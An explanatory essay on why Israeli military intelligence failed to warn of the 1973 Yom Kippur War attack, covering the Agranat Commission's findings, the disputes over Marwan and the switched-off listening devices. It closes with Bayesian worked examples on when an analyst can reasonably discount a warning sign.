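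At the meeting on 3 October, AMAN had air photographs showing 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries. Brookings counts 250 forward tanks six months earlier, and there had been two batteries in May. The exact figures deserve some caution, particularly the spring ones, but other accounts also describe an exceptional build-up. The Agranat Commission called the enemy deployments along the fronts unprecedented in size, and Gross cites a history by Chaim Herzog, an Israeli general, which describes the Syrian build-up as unparalleled. Many of the missiles had reached Syria only that summer, which explains part of the increase in batteries. Even so, the build-up undermined Shalev's argument that Meir should trust AMAN because it had been right in the spring, when Syria had less than a third as many tanks opposite the Golan.

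AMAN attributed the Syrian build-up to fear of another Israeli attack, after Israeli pilots shot down 12 or 13 Syrian aircraft on 13 September. But on 5 October Zeira told the General Staff that Syria had been in a state of emergency since 5 September, according to the minutes reported in Ynet's *How Israel's generals were taken by 'complete surprise' in 1973* (2018). If he had the date right, the emergency began eight days before the air battle, so the battle cannot explain why it began. He also told them that the Syrians had practised occupying the Golan, which fits preparation for an attack better than preparation for defence.

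Meir had her own doubts about the supposed fear. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) describes her asking in cabinet what the Arabs were afraid of, and the intelligence branch replying that "the Arabs are always apprehensive". No troop movement could refute this answer, because an army moves up to the front whether it fears an attack or is about to launch one.

Major General Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded the northern front, also received a telephone warning about Syria. He testified that his command tried to verify it with the General Staff, which knew nothing about it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures*.

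### The Egyptian exercise

The Egyptian press announced an exercise, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October. Egypt used it as cover to call up reserves and send ammunition and supplies to the canal. Zeira told the General Staff that the Egyptians had brought in 300 more artillery pieces, moved many tanks towards the waterline and held large paratroop drills.

The deception worked partly because nearly everyone taking part thought they were on an exercise, so an Israeli listening to Egyptian radio traffic would mostly have heard people who believed it. When the Israelis later questioned about 4,000 prisoners, they found only one who had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th. Of 18 captured colonels, four had known by the 4th. About 95 percent of the prisoners learned of it on the morning of the attack.

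The exercise was still poor evidence against an attack, since a real attack would have needed the same guns and bridges at the front. The Mossad had received a report that war might develop out of a large Egyptian exercise. According to the telegram published by the Israel State Archives, Zamir reminded Marwan of this report in London, and Marwan said that this was exactly what was happening. Patton's rule from 1959, to treat every exercise as a possible deployment, would have helped AMAN here, though AMAN would also have had to apply it in May.

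Israel had its own list of indicators. A classified document gave 14 signs that an attack was imminent, including the deployment of Egyptian special forces on the front line. Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, told the commission that none of the signs had been apparent before the attack. This worried Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff who sat on the commission, and he wondered whether the document had fallen into Egyptian hands, The Jerusalem Post reports. Gonen was answering for his own command, so his testimony needs some caution. Hundreds of guns arrived in plain view, but if Gonen was right, the signs on the list were steps that the Egyptians could hide or leave until the end.

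AMAN could have collected and analysed more intelligence. On 1 October Zeira refused to call up more analysts, and he chose not to switch on some highly sensitive listening systems. If he was already convinced that he was watching an exercise, he would have seen little reason to do either.

### The Soviet aircraft

On the night of 4 October, AMAN learned that Soviet families were leaving Syria. This was the hardest sign to explain, because an Egyptian exercise gave the Soviets no reason to remove families. The next morning Zeira told the General Staff that 11 Soviet transport aircraft had flown to Egypt and that most Soviet vessels had left Alexandria, which he called "very very rare".

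Zeira offered three explanations. The Soviets might fear an Israeli attack, they might fear that their own allies would attack Israel, or there might be trouble between Moscow and the two Arab governments. The second explanation was correct, and he had presented it to the whole General Staff. Then, according to the minutes in Ynet, he said that none of this changed AMAN's basic assessment and that the likelihood of war was "low and even lower than low", although he admitted that there were more question marks than 24 hours before.

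Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted Zeira's view with more unease. He observed that the Egyptian deployment suited attack as well as defence, and that Israel had no proof that the Arabs were not about to attack. He raised the army's state of alert but did not call up the reserves, because he expected a further warning if an attack was coming.

Another warning, a four-sentence message marked "urgent", arrived at 4.45 that afternoon. Gross prints the declassified text. It reported that the Syrians were expelling their Soviet experts and had said this was because Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel. The message settled which of Zeira's three explanations was right. It is probably the neglected warning that Gilboa describes.

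AMAN did not send the government a report based on the message until 6.35 the next morning. One officer remembered his shift commander telling him that the head of intelligence had ordered them to hold it. Zeira said he could not remember doing so, but he offered the commission a possible reason: "we did not assess that the message added anything to our existing assessment". He wrote that he may also have been hoping for something more significant.

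### The review of 5 October

AMAN's written review that day was titled "Alert Status and Activity in Syria and Egypt as of 051000 Oct. 73". It covered information up to 10 a.m., so it did not include the afternoon's message. Even without that message, the signs it listed should have led any experienced reader to conclude that both armies had finished preparing and were close to attacking.

Yet paragraph 40 rated the probability that Egypt meant to resume fighting as "low". The accepted explanation for the Syrian army's deployment was still that it was defensive.

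Most of AMAN's own experts no longer believed this. Later research on the directorate found that, by this stage, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs in its research division thought war was certain or highly likely. None of the ministers and generals who used AMAN's estimates knew about this disagreement, and the estimates they received looked like the agreed view of the whole service.

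If that count is right, the signs had persuaded most of the people who studied them closely by the last day, but their superiors, who decided what the review would conclude, still believed the Concept. A line reporting that five of six specialists disagreed might have influenced the political leaders more than another page of troop movements, because they could judge a disagreement among experts but were much less willing to overrule the experts on the meaning of an artillery deployment. Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, later spoke of AMAN's international prestige and said, according to Ynet, "we were almost prisoners of our own myth".

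Meir's government did take one precaution that day. According to Tsoref, in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, Israel cabled its embassy in Washington to ask Secretary of State Kissinger to assure Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that Israel had no intention of attacking. This fitted the harmless explanation, because if the Arabs were massing troops out of fear, the assurance might have calmed them. Israel also warned in the cable that it would respond to an attack with full force, and asked in a marginal note for military equipment in case war came.

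### The last night

After Marwan again used the code word for war, Zamir met him in London late on 5 October. Marwan's report included verifiable details. The Egyptian war plan called for naval vessels to move to Tobruk in Libya 36 hours before the attack, and for the national airline's aircraft to leave for Libya 24 hours before. Both had happened. Egyptian airliners due to fly from London and Munich to Cairo had flown empty to Benghazi that day, leaving their passengers behind. Marwan also said the Egyptians were surprised at how little Israel was doing. They supposed the Israelis were either so confident that they were waiting to destroy the Egyptian army, or did not understand what was going on.

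Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3.50 a.m. on 6 October. At about 4.30, according to the Agranat Commission, AMAN notified the army that war would begin on both fronts at 18.00. *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* (Israel State Archives, 2023) says that Zamir's message moved the accepted estimates from "low probability" to near certainty. Weeks of evidence about tanks, guns and missiles had not done so. The message followed a few hours with one source, who had also supplied the first clause of the Concept.

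The change also altered how people read the older signs. At the ministers' meeting on 6 October, Dayan called the Soviet advisers' departure a "red light", according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Knew of Imminent Attack Before Yom Kippur War, Did Not Strike* (2021), though they had already been leaving the day before. Zeira may not have been fully convinced even then. The commission found that early that morning he concluded war would break out that day, but a historian quoted by Ynet says he was still trying to persuade the leadership that it would not.

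At 8.05 Elazar asked for a large mobilisation of reservists and Dayan for a smaller one. Meir sided with Elazar but decided against striking first because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor.

Marwan's warning also gave the wrong hour, because he expected an attack towards evening and the Egyptian plans he knew set it for 18.00. On 3 October the Egyptian war minister had gone to Damascus, where the Syrians wanted to start earlier in the day, and the two sides compromised on 14.00. Israel had about nine and a half hours from AMAN's notice instead of two days, and the army planned as though it had four more hours. The commission found that the mistake about the hour further disrupted the regular forces, particularly along the canal, where the tanks were not in their planned defensive positions in time.

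The full government met at noon, and Dayan told the ministers that war was expected at 18.00. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir told them that the hour was not certain and might be 16.00. The sirens began at about 14.00, while she was speaking, and she said, "So they did surprise us, after all."

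## What did the Agranat Commission blame, and has its finding held up?

On 18 November 1973, six weeks after the war began, Meir's government set up a state commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. Its other members were Moshe Landau, also a Supreme Court judge, Yitzhak Nebenzahl, the state comptroller, and two retired chiefs of staff, Yigael Yadin and Haim Laskov. The cabinet asked the commission to examine what Israel had known about the enemy's moves and intentions, how soldiers and civilians had assessed that information and acted on it, and how ready the army had been. The commission heard witnesses behind closed doors and published an interim report in early April 1974. The final report of January 1975 had more than 1,500 pages, but only its introduction became public, according to IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee*. For years, Israelis relied mainly on the short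 interim report when they argued about the failure.

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure. AMAN's leaders had shown "obdurate adherence" to the Concept, although events had made it obsolete. The head of AMAN had assured the army that he could always warn of an all-out war in time for an orderly call-up of the reserves. In the last days before the war, AMAN had received numerous warning reports and misread them.

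The commission blamed the misreading on the Concept, so those two reasons are one. The promise of warning was a separate mistake, and it probably did as much damage. An intelligence service will sometimes be wrong, and an army can survive that if it has a plan for being surprised. The Israeli army had no such plan because it relied on the promise. The promise also led generals and ministers to take "low probability" to mean that war was unlikely and that AMAN would tell them in time if it turned out to be wrong. But AMAN could do that only if its head, Zeira, first stopped believing that war was unlikely, so the army's protection against his errors depended on his own judgment.

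The commission described Zeira as an officer of outstanding ability who had held his post for only a year. He had inherited the Concept, but he strengthened it and acted as the final arbiter of intelligence in Israel. Shalev, who had run research since 1967, testified that he had been willing to reconsider the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his estimates had never departed from it. It recommended that Zeira, Shalev and Elazar, the chief of staff, lose their posts. It said Elazar should have proposed a partial mobilisation at the start of the week and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

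The commission was much gentler with the ministers. It considered only their direct responsibility and did not judge their responsibility to parliament. It found that Dayan had no duty to order more than his military advisers recommended, and it praised Meir for mobilising the reserves on the Saturday morning. The finding on Dayan is hard to reconcile with the one on Elazar, because both men had relied on Zeira's estimate and Dayan had been to the Golan to look for himself. If Elazar should have mobilised without knowing what Egypt intended, then a wrong estimate of Egypt's intentions was not enough by itself to cause the surprise.

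The commission also criticised AMAN's monopoly on estimates, and its proposals for ending it reshaped Israeli intelligence.

### The devices that Zeira left off

In one sentence of its interim report, the commission criticises Zeira for "exaggerated caution" because he did not take further measures that might have revealed important information. It was almost certainly referring in part to what Israelis call the "special means of collection", whose exact nature is still secret. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*, a summary of an article by Bar-Joseph, cites a description of battery-operated devices attached to telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. They reportedly picked up calls as well as conversations in the rooms where the telephones and telex machines stood.

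Menachem Digli, who headed AMAN's collection department, told the commission that he asked Zeira to switch the devices on two or three times a day, from Sunday to Thursday of the last week. Zeira agreed only on Friday night, about 14 hours before the attack. Digli did not expect war either. According to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Digli thought only that the situation was unusual and that Israel should make the most of what it had.

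Zeira had a reason to be careful, because the Egyptians had apparently found some Israeli equipment in the summer of 1973. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* explains that from June AMAN switched the devices on only for a maintenance test of a few hours every few weeks, and that only Zeira could order more. But he had also told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. He testified that he would use them in "a situation of uncertainty", and that he had felt uncertain only on 30 September and 1 October, and again on 4 and 5 October. Between those dates he had no doubt that he was watching an exercise. His rule was circular, because he would check the Concept only once he had begun to doubt it. By Digli's account he also broke the rule, since the devices stayed off even on 30 September and 1 October.

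Zeira's superiors did not know the devices were off. Dayan testified that he had been certain they were on, and that this was largely why he believed Egypt could not plan a war unnoticed. Meir had also thought they were on, according to Ynetnews' *Golda Meir protocols from Agranat Commission released*. The silence reassured them both, but devices that are off stay silent whether or not an attack is coming. Landau put it to Zeira that he had answered Dayan's question about the devices by saying there was "absolutely no chatter". Zeira replied that he had not been referring to the devices. Asked why he hadn't consulted Elazar, he said that he did not usually pass the buck upwards, and Nebenzahl told him that this was "a matter of life and death". Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* prints these exchanges.

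Bar-Joseph sees the episode as part of a pattern. INSS's *Sudden Attack*, a review of one of his books, reports his view that failures of warning often begin with conscious acts by intelligence chiefs. The declassified testimony supports him for 1973, as it shows that the devices were off while the men who most needed to know believed they were on.

It is unclear whether the devices would have saved Israel from surprise. Zeira testified that once they were on, they gave no sign of war until it started. Very few Egyptians knew of the attack in advance, so most conversations would have revealed nothing, but lines near Cairo might have carried those of the few who did know.

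Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, accepts that Zeira misled his superiors but thinks the Concept a poor explanation for it. He also claims that Dayan knew the devices were off. On this theory, Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to attack first, so that the regular army could stop them on a new defensive line and the war would break the political deadlock. The theory contradicts Dayan's testimony and infers his motives from his policy. Raz has a better case against the Concept as an explanation. Zeira's confidence that there would be no war may explain why he left the devices off, but not why he let Dayan and Elazar think they were on. Bar-Joseph doubts that anyone will ever fully explain that.

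### Was it a matter of temperament?

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, argue that leading AMAN officers held on to the accepted view while the evidence turned against it because they had a strong need for closure. Need for closure is the desire for a firm answer in place of uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure tend to settle on an answer early and then resist reopening it.

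Some of the later testimony fits the commission's finding. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded AMAN's signals intelligence unit, grew worried about the Egyptian front and asked for 100 to 150 reservists. He testified that Zeira refused to give him even a quarter of one and said intelligence was supposed to "calm the nerves of the country". Zeira's nephew Yosef, also an intelligence officer, described an atmosphere that intimidated dissenters. He had to leave a meeting because he would not retract an opposing view.

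But other testimony from the same release suggests a cause other than Zeira's personality. Yonah Bandman, who headed the Egypt desk, said that most analysts still believed on 5 October that the build-up was an exercise, partly because they had been right about a similar one in May. Bob reports both accounts in *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. Bandman's contradicts the later finding that five of the six senior analysts expected war by then. He had his own estimates to defend, so his count deserves some suspicion. If he was right, though, many more analysts shared the error than a theory about one or two rigid men suggests.

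The theory also has a methodological problem. *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) discusses a book in which Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott develop the argument about personality. In his introduction, the political scientist Robert Jervis admits that he and almost everyone else in the field had studied intelligence failures without comparing them to successes. A trait found in every failure may also be present in the successes, as it was with Zeira, who was just as sure of himself in May 1973, when he was right.

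Bar-Joseph and McDermott try to address this difficulty by pairing each failure with a later success from the same war. For Israel, the success came on 12 October, when Mossad officials bypassed the normal channels to reach their chief during a meeting with Meir. They told him that Egypt was preparing a new offensive, and Israel had time to prepare. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, accepts that leaders' personalities mattered in these cases but is not convinced that learning explains the difference between the failures and the successes. The comparison is also weak because nobody in Israel doubted by 12 October that Egypt would fight, so believing the warning did not require an open mind.

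Zeira's temperament probably explains why junior officers' doubts had so little effect. It is less helpful in explaining where the Concept came from, because AMAN held it before he arrived.

### The ministers' share

The journalist Amir Oren (2022) argues in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* that the commission blamed the wrong people, because it was strongly biased in favour of Meir and Dayan and sacrificed several generals to placate the public. He writes that Yadin went easy on Meir because he wanted to join her cabinet. Yadin had also challenged AMAN's monopoly before the commission did, in a 1963 report that recommended second opinions from the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry. So at least one member had reached part of the commission's diagnosis before the inquiry began, although that doesn't make it wrong.

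Meir's testimony does not fit the charge that Yadin was lenient. Ynetnews describes his questions as more invasive than those of the other members, who defended her. He asked whether she had avoided a call-up because an election was near and her party was telling voters that all was quiet. She called the idea "unthinkable".

Oren's more important argument, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (2023), is that Israel's leaders did not call up the reserves because they thought the regular army would hold. Oren calls this belief the real Concept. He says that about 36 hours before the attack, Dayan and Elazar, and later Meir, stopped relying on the "low probability" estimate and began to take diplomatic and military precautions because they suspected war might come. If he is right, a better estimate from AMAN would have changed little.

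The events of 6 October count against the strong version of this. Within hours of Marwan's warning, Elazar asked for a large mobilisation and Meir agreed to it. They would hardly have done so if they had thought the regulars were enough, so the estimate did make a difference. But the spring alarm supports Oren's view. The army called up some reserves then, although AMAN rated war as very unlikely, so Israel's leaders knew how to guard against an estimate they did not fully trust, but in October they waited. Meir told the commission that nobody had proposed a call-up on 5 October and that she had agonised ever since over why she hadn't. Haim Bar-Lev, a minister and former chief of staff, had tried to console her by saying that she could not have been expected to suggest it when none of the many generals in the room had.

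The ministers also saw less of the intelligence than AMAN did. The Mossad's report that the Egyptian exercise would turn into a war never reached Meir. AMAN had replied that it knew this was a drill, and the source had answered that the war would start as a drill. On 5 October Zeira told ministers that the Soviet aircraft had probably come to evacuate people, or perhaps for something else. Yadin maintained that Zeira had known for certain that they had come to evacuate people. Meir agreed that Zeira should have told the ministers, though she thought he had been afraid that a leak would lose him a source. She and Dayan bear more of the blame than the commission gave them, but more for relying on a thin line of regular troops than for misjudging evidence that AMAN had already filtered.

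### Egyptian deception and the loyalty of Marwan

Egypt worked hard to mislead Israel, and the commission acknowledged that the exercise had succeeded as a cover. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, finds praise in Egyptian accounts for the plan's ingenuity, but also surprise that Israel missed the meaning of the last preparations. Deception and the Concept are compatible explanations, because a cover story offers an innocent reason for what the enemy can see anyway, and AMAN was looking for such reasons.

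In a 1993 book, Zeira made the more radical claim that Egypt planted the Concept, using Marwan as a double agent. Zeira is not a neutral judge, because the theory moves the blame from AMAN to the Mossad, and Bar-Joseph's *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold* accuses him of exposing Marwan's identity.

Others without Zeira's stake in the matter have since reached the same conclusion. In 2025 the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation by the journalist Ronen Bergman, based on unpublished intelligence files. According to Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, the investigation found that Marwan attended meetings from late August at which Sadat and Assad chose 6 October, but gave his handlers other dates. It also quoted remarks, published after his death, by Shlomo Gazit, who rebuilt AMAN after the war and considered Marwan central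 to the Egyptian deception. The Mossad called the findings "baseless". A former AMAN researcher, writing for the Israeli think tank ICGS, adds that in mid-September Marwan reported an attack planned for the end of the year, then reported nothing more until 4 October.

Bar-Joseph's *A Question of Loyalty* reviews the case that Marwan was a double agent and finds it groundless, and a reviewer in the CIA's journal found his book on Marwan convincing. Marwan's last warning is the hardest fact for the double-agent theory to explain. Egypt's plan depended on Israel's reserves staying at home, and the warning got them moving before the first shot. The ICGS article replies that he had to say something to keep his credibility and deliberately said it too late. That would explain any late warning, even an honest spy's. His silence in September is suspicious, but Oren notes that the two general staffs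 ratified the date only on 3 October, so an honest source might have had no firm date to report.

Whether Marwan deceived Israel matters less to the commission's finding than the heated dispute suggests. The ICGS author is convinced that he did, but does not absolve AMAN or Zeira, because independent reports and signs pointed clearly to an attack. Even if Egypt planted the Concept, AMAN kept believing it while Syrian tanks gathered below the Golan.

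### Contempt, culture and groupthink

Kissinger thought the failure was cultural, writing that Western ideas of rationality had no place for "starting an un-winnable war to restore self-respect". Rezk tested this against declassified British and American papers and found nearly the reverse. Analysts in both countries understood that a limited victory might be enough for Sadat, and they warned repeatedly that he would have to fight if diplomacy failed. But they underestimated his army's ability to win such a victory. They considered Egypt militarily bankrupt, partly because of their ideas about Arab culture and partly because Sadat had expelled his Soviet advisers in 1972. When a young British colonel predicted an Egyptian attack, a general dismissed it because the Israelis called their canal defences impregnable.

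Rezk's evidence suggests that a low opinion of Egypt reinforced the Concept, though it concerns London and Washington and so cannot show what AMAN thought. People could hold that opinion without having seen Marwan's documents. Meir told the commission that Israelis were used to thinking Sadat "wasn't a serious man", because he kept announcing dates and letting them pass. Shalev later admitted that AMAN had misjudged Sadat as weak. Someone who believed this would not worry much about an Egyptian exercise, whether or not he thought Egypt needed bombers before it would go to war.

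Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, still lists contempt for the enemy among the patterns of 1973, along with groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Groupthink does not quite describe AMAN. The intelligence officers of the navy and of the northern command both concluded that the enemy was preparing for war, and the head of naval intelligence warned his commander on 30 September. They voiced their doubts, but their superiors overruled them or did not pass their views on, which is a failure of hierarchy. Groupthink better describes the ministers and generals on 5 October, each of whom was uneasy and took comfort from the others' silence. Oren dislikes the word as a charge against intelligence officers but accepts it for the leaders' shared faith in the standing army.

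### Cause or excuse?

The Concept did cause AMAN's wrong estimate. The best evidence is Zeira's own testimony that he refused to use the devices because he was certain he was watching an exercise. But a wrong estimate alone would not have left both fronts so thinly held. The army also had no plan for being surprised, and leaders expected a second chance to mobilise. The Concept served partly as an excuse for those failures. Dayan used it that way when he told the commission that he had never heard an estimate that disputed Zeira's, since a low probability of war did not settle what Israel should do about it.

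Zeira's defence of the estimate itself deserves more consideration than it usually gets. He told the commission that Egypt had massed troops for exercises in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973, and that an officer who sees this for the fourth time will take it for a drill. The commission replied that the October deployment was unprecedented in size. Whether that should have changed his mind depends on how much more often a deployment of that size comes before an attack than before an exercise, which the number of earlier exercises does not show.

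## When is it reasonable to discount a warning sign?

Zeira and the Agranat Commission disagreed about how often a deployment like Egypt's appears when no attack is coming. Whether the deployment should have changed Zeira's mind also depends on how likely it was to appear if an attack was coming, and how likely an attack was before anyone saw the deployment.

### What makes a sign strong

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, explains diagnosticity with the example of a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness the patient has, because many illnesses cause a fever. Troops massed at a border are similar, because they may be there for an exercise or an attack.

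In Heuer's experience, most analysts pick the explanation that seems likeliest and check whether the evidence fits it. But most evidence fits several explanations. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a later chapter of the same book, recommends taking one item of evidence at a time and asking how probable it would be if each hypothesis were true. An item that is equally probable under all of them has no diagnostic value, whether it is reassuring or alarming. For example, the announcement of an exercise fits a real exercise very well, but it also fits an attack that uses an exercise as cover.

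Missing signs are evidence too, but the analyst has to ask why nobody has seen an expected step. The enemy may not have taken it or may have hidden it, or the collectors may not have looked. For the same reason, Heuer advises analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they have no proof of it, since a good deception leaves little evidence. That advice needs a limit, because an analyst can dismiss any reassuring sign as deception just as easily as AMAN found innocent causes for alarming ones.

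### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a sign should change an opinion. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how he and other CIA analysts tested it as a tool for intelligence work. He writes it as

R = P × L

P is the prior odds of war against no war, before the analyst counts the new sign. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the sign if war is coming divided by its probability if war is not coming. R is the revised odds after the analyst counts the sign, and it becomes P when the next sign arrives.

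Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops deploy to a border, and the analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio, L, is therefore 2, and the odds of war double. A ratio below 1 would lower the odds, and a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged.

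The CIA used Bayes' rule from 1974 to 1976 to follow the risk of another Arab-Israeli war. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example of a very weak sign from that work. Israel's finance minister said on the radio that the country's economic situation was one of war and scarcity. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria at 10 percent before the broadcast. The analyst judges the remark 99 percent likely if Israel is planning one and 80 percent likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, so the probability rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

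It would be reasonable to pay little attention to this remark on its own. But the ratios for independent signs multiply, so eleven signs of the same strength would raise the probability from 10 percent to more than 50 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose that an intelligence service assumes that a hostile neighbour will not attack without bombers it does not yet have. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If the assumption holds, the probability of war in the next few weeks is 0.001. If it fails, the probability is 0.2. The analysts are 90 percent sure of the assumption, so the overall probability of war is

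0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 1 in 50. Almost all of this, 0.02 out of 0.0209, comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. An analyst who forgets that possibility starts from 1 in 1,000 instead.

Three signs then appear. The neighbour cancels its soldiers' leave, which is 1.5 times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. It moves bridging equipment up to the river on the border, which is 4 times as likely if war is coming. Its main ally flies the families of its military advisers home, which is 25 times as likely. If the signs are independent, the analyst can multiply these likelihood ratios to get a combined ratio of 150.

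A prior of 1 in 50 means odds of 1 to 49. The three signs raise the odds to 150 to 49, a probability of about 75 percent. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same signs give odds of 150 to 999, or about 13 percent.

Now suppose the analyst explains away the evacuation, perhaps as the result of a quarrel between the ally and the neighbour, and cuts its ratio from 25 to 2. The combined ratio falls from 150 to 12.

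| Probability of war | Starting from 1 in 50 | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 2% | 0.1% |
| After the neighbour cancels leave | 3% | 0.15% |
| After it also moves bridging equipment | 11% | 0.6% |
| After the families leave, with a ratio of 25 | 75% | 13% |
| After the families leave, with the ratio cut to 2 | 20% | 1.2% |

The two analysts at the extremes have seen the same events, but one thinks war is likely and the other puts the chance at about 1 in 80. Forgetting that the assumption is uncertain divides the odds by about 20, and explaining away the evacuation divides them by another 12.5.

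### How low a probability still calls for action

A government should act when the probability of war, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, is greater than the cost of acting. Suppose that mobilising before an attack would avoid a loss 50 times the cost of mobilising. The threshold is then 1 in 50, or 2 percent. A government that mobilised 50 times at exactly this probability could expect 49 false alarms and one real attack, and the loss avoided in that attack would equal the cost of all 50 mobilisations.

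Of the four results with all three signs, only one, 1.2 percent, is below the threshold. An analyst who put the probability of war at 13 or 20 percent could truthfully report that war was unlikely, but the government should still call up its reserves. Ministers could not tell from AMAN's phrase "low probability" whether it meant 13 percent or 1.2 percent.

The decision can also depend on how one person reads one sign. After the neighbour has cancelled leave and moved its bridges, an analyst who started from 1 in 1,000 will reach the threshold if they judge the evacuation to have a ratio of about 3.4 or more. Judging the ratio to be 4 rather than 2 would therefore change the decision, and the analyst making that judgment was nearly certain of peace before the families left.

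The rule assumes that mobilising would avoid the whole loss. If it would avoid only half, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. The case against mobilising should also include the trust that a service loses after a false alarm, and the chance that mobilising frightens the other side into attacking. The rule also assumes that the decision can't be postponed. If a clearer warning is sure to come in time, waiting may be better, which is why AMAN's promise of several days' warning did so much harm.

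Taken literally, the rule would also have the service in the example mobilise before it saw any sign, because its prior is slightly above 2 percent. No country that depends on reservists can stay mobilised for long. A prior that high is probably better seen as a reason to keep a regular force that can survive a surprise, or to make partial call-ups like Israel's in spring 1973.

### Good reasons to discount a sign

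Some warning signs are weak evidence. If an army moves its bridges forward every autumn and has never attacked, another autumn move has a small likelihood ratio. The analyst still needs to check that this year's move resembles the earlier ones in size and kind. The Agranat Commission argued that Egypt's move in 1973 did not.

A strong prior belief can also justify disbelief. In the Slate Star Codex post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), a friend in Berkeley tells the author that she saw a coyote walk past her house, and he believes her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she reported a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. He is right to let what he already believes affect whether he trusts the same witness.

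Suppose a friend reports seeing a polar bear in Berkeley. The numbers here are invented, but assume that people report a polar bear whenever there is one, and also once in every 1,000 times when there isn't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which makes it very strong evidence. But if the prior probability of a polar bear is one in ten million, the report raises it only to about one in 10,000. The listener can accept that the evidence is very strong and still conclude that the friend is almost certainly wrong.

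But the prior has to deserve that much trust. Evidence about a government's intentions goes out of date, unlike the abundant evidence behind the belief about polar bears. Zlotnick gives the example of the summer of 1962, when Soviet leaders assured the world that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an honest assurance would not have held for ever, because governments make new decisions. He concludes that evidence about current policy loses diagnostic value as time passes. Similarly, Marwan's reports about the weapons Sadat was waiting for were good grounds for a low prior when he made them, but much poorer grounds a year after Sadat had changed his plan.

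Signs with a common cause also deserve less weight than they seem to. Suppose that the neighbour holds an exercise in one month out of twenty, and that both exercises and attacks always involve cancelled leave and guns at the border. In other months neither sign appears. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 20, because it is certain before an attack and has a probability of 1 in 20 otherwise. In peacetime the two signs always appear together, so the pair also has a probability of 1 in 20, and its likelihood ratio is still 20. An analyst who multiplied the separate ratios would wrongly get 400. From a prior of 1 in 50, the correct ratio gives a 29 percent probability of attack, and the mistaken one gives 89 percent. Someone who counts ticks on an indicator list makes this mistake whenever several items belong to the same exercise.

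### The price of an innocent explanation

Zlotnick describes a case in which an analyst may reasonably give troop movements very little weight. A big power has been threatening a small neighbour, and its troops are now reported to be moving towards the border. "No invasion" could mean that the big power will leave its neighbour alone, or that it will apply strong pressure without invading. The threats and military alerts have already made the first almost impossible. Troop movements are nearly as likely in a campaign of pressure as before an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

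He presents this as a familiar frustration for experienced analysts, whose evidence often becomes ambiguous just as a crisis peaks. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but evidence that fits both invasion and pressure can still make invasion more likely. Suppose that before the crisis an analyst gave 5 percent to an invasion, 15 percent to pressure without invasion and 80 percent to calm. If the threats rule out calm, pressure is still three times as likely as invasion, but the probability of invasion has risen to 25 percent. The analyst may then say that the troops add nothing new, but must keep the estimate at 25 percent rather than return to 5.

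So an innocent explanation for a warning sign does not return the analyst to the original prior. The sign makes calm less probable, and the innocent explanation may take up only part of the lost probability, with the rest going to the threatening explanation. For example, if Zeira had thought his three explanations for the Soviet evacuation equally likely, he would have had to put the chance that the Soviets expected their allies to attack at one in three.

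### Counting the assumption twice

The analyst in the worked example cut the evacuation's ratio from 25 to 2, and whether that was right depends on the reason. If the ally sends families home at that time every year, the evacuation is a weaker sign of attack, and 2 may be the correct ratio. But the analyst may have reasoned that the neighbour won't attack without bombers, so the families must be leaving for some other reason. That counts the assumption twice, once to set the prior at 1 in 1,000 and again to weaken the evidence against it.

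This mistake is hard to notice because the conclusion sounds sensible: "War is unlikely, so this is probably not a sign of war." That can be true, as it is for the polar bear, but the prior already accounts for how unlikely war is, and including it in the likelihood ratio would count it twice.

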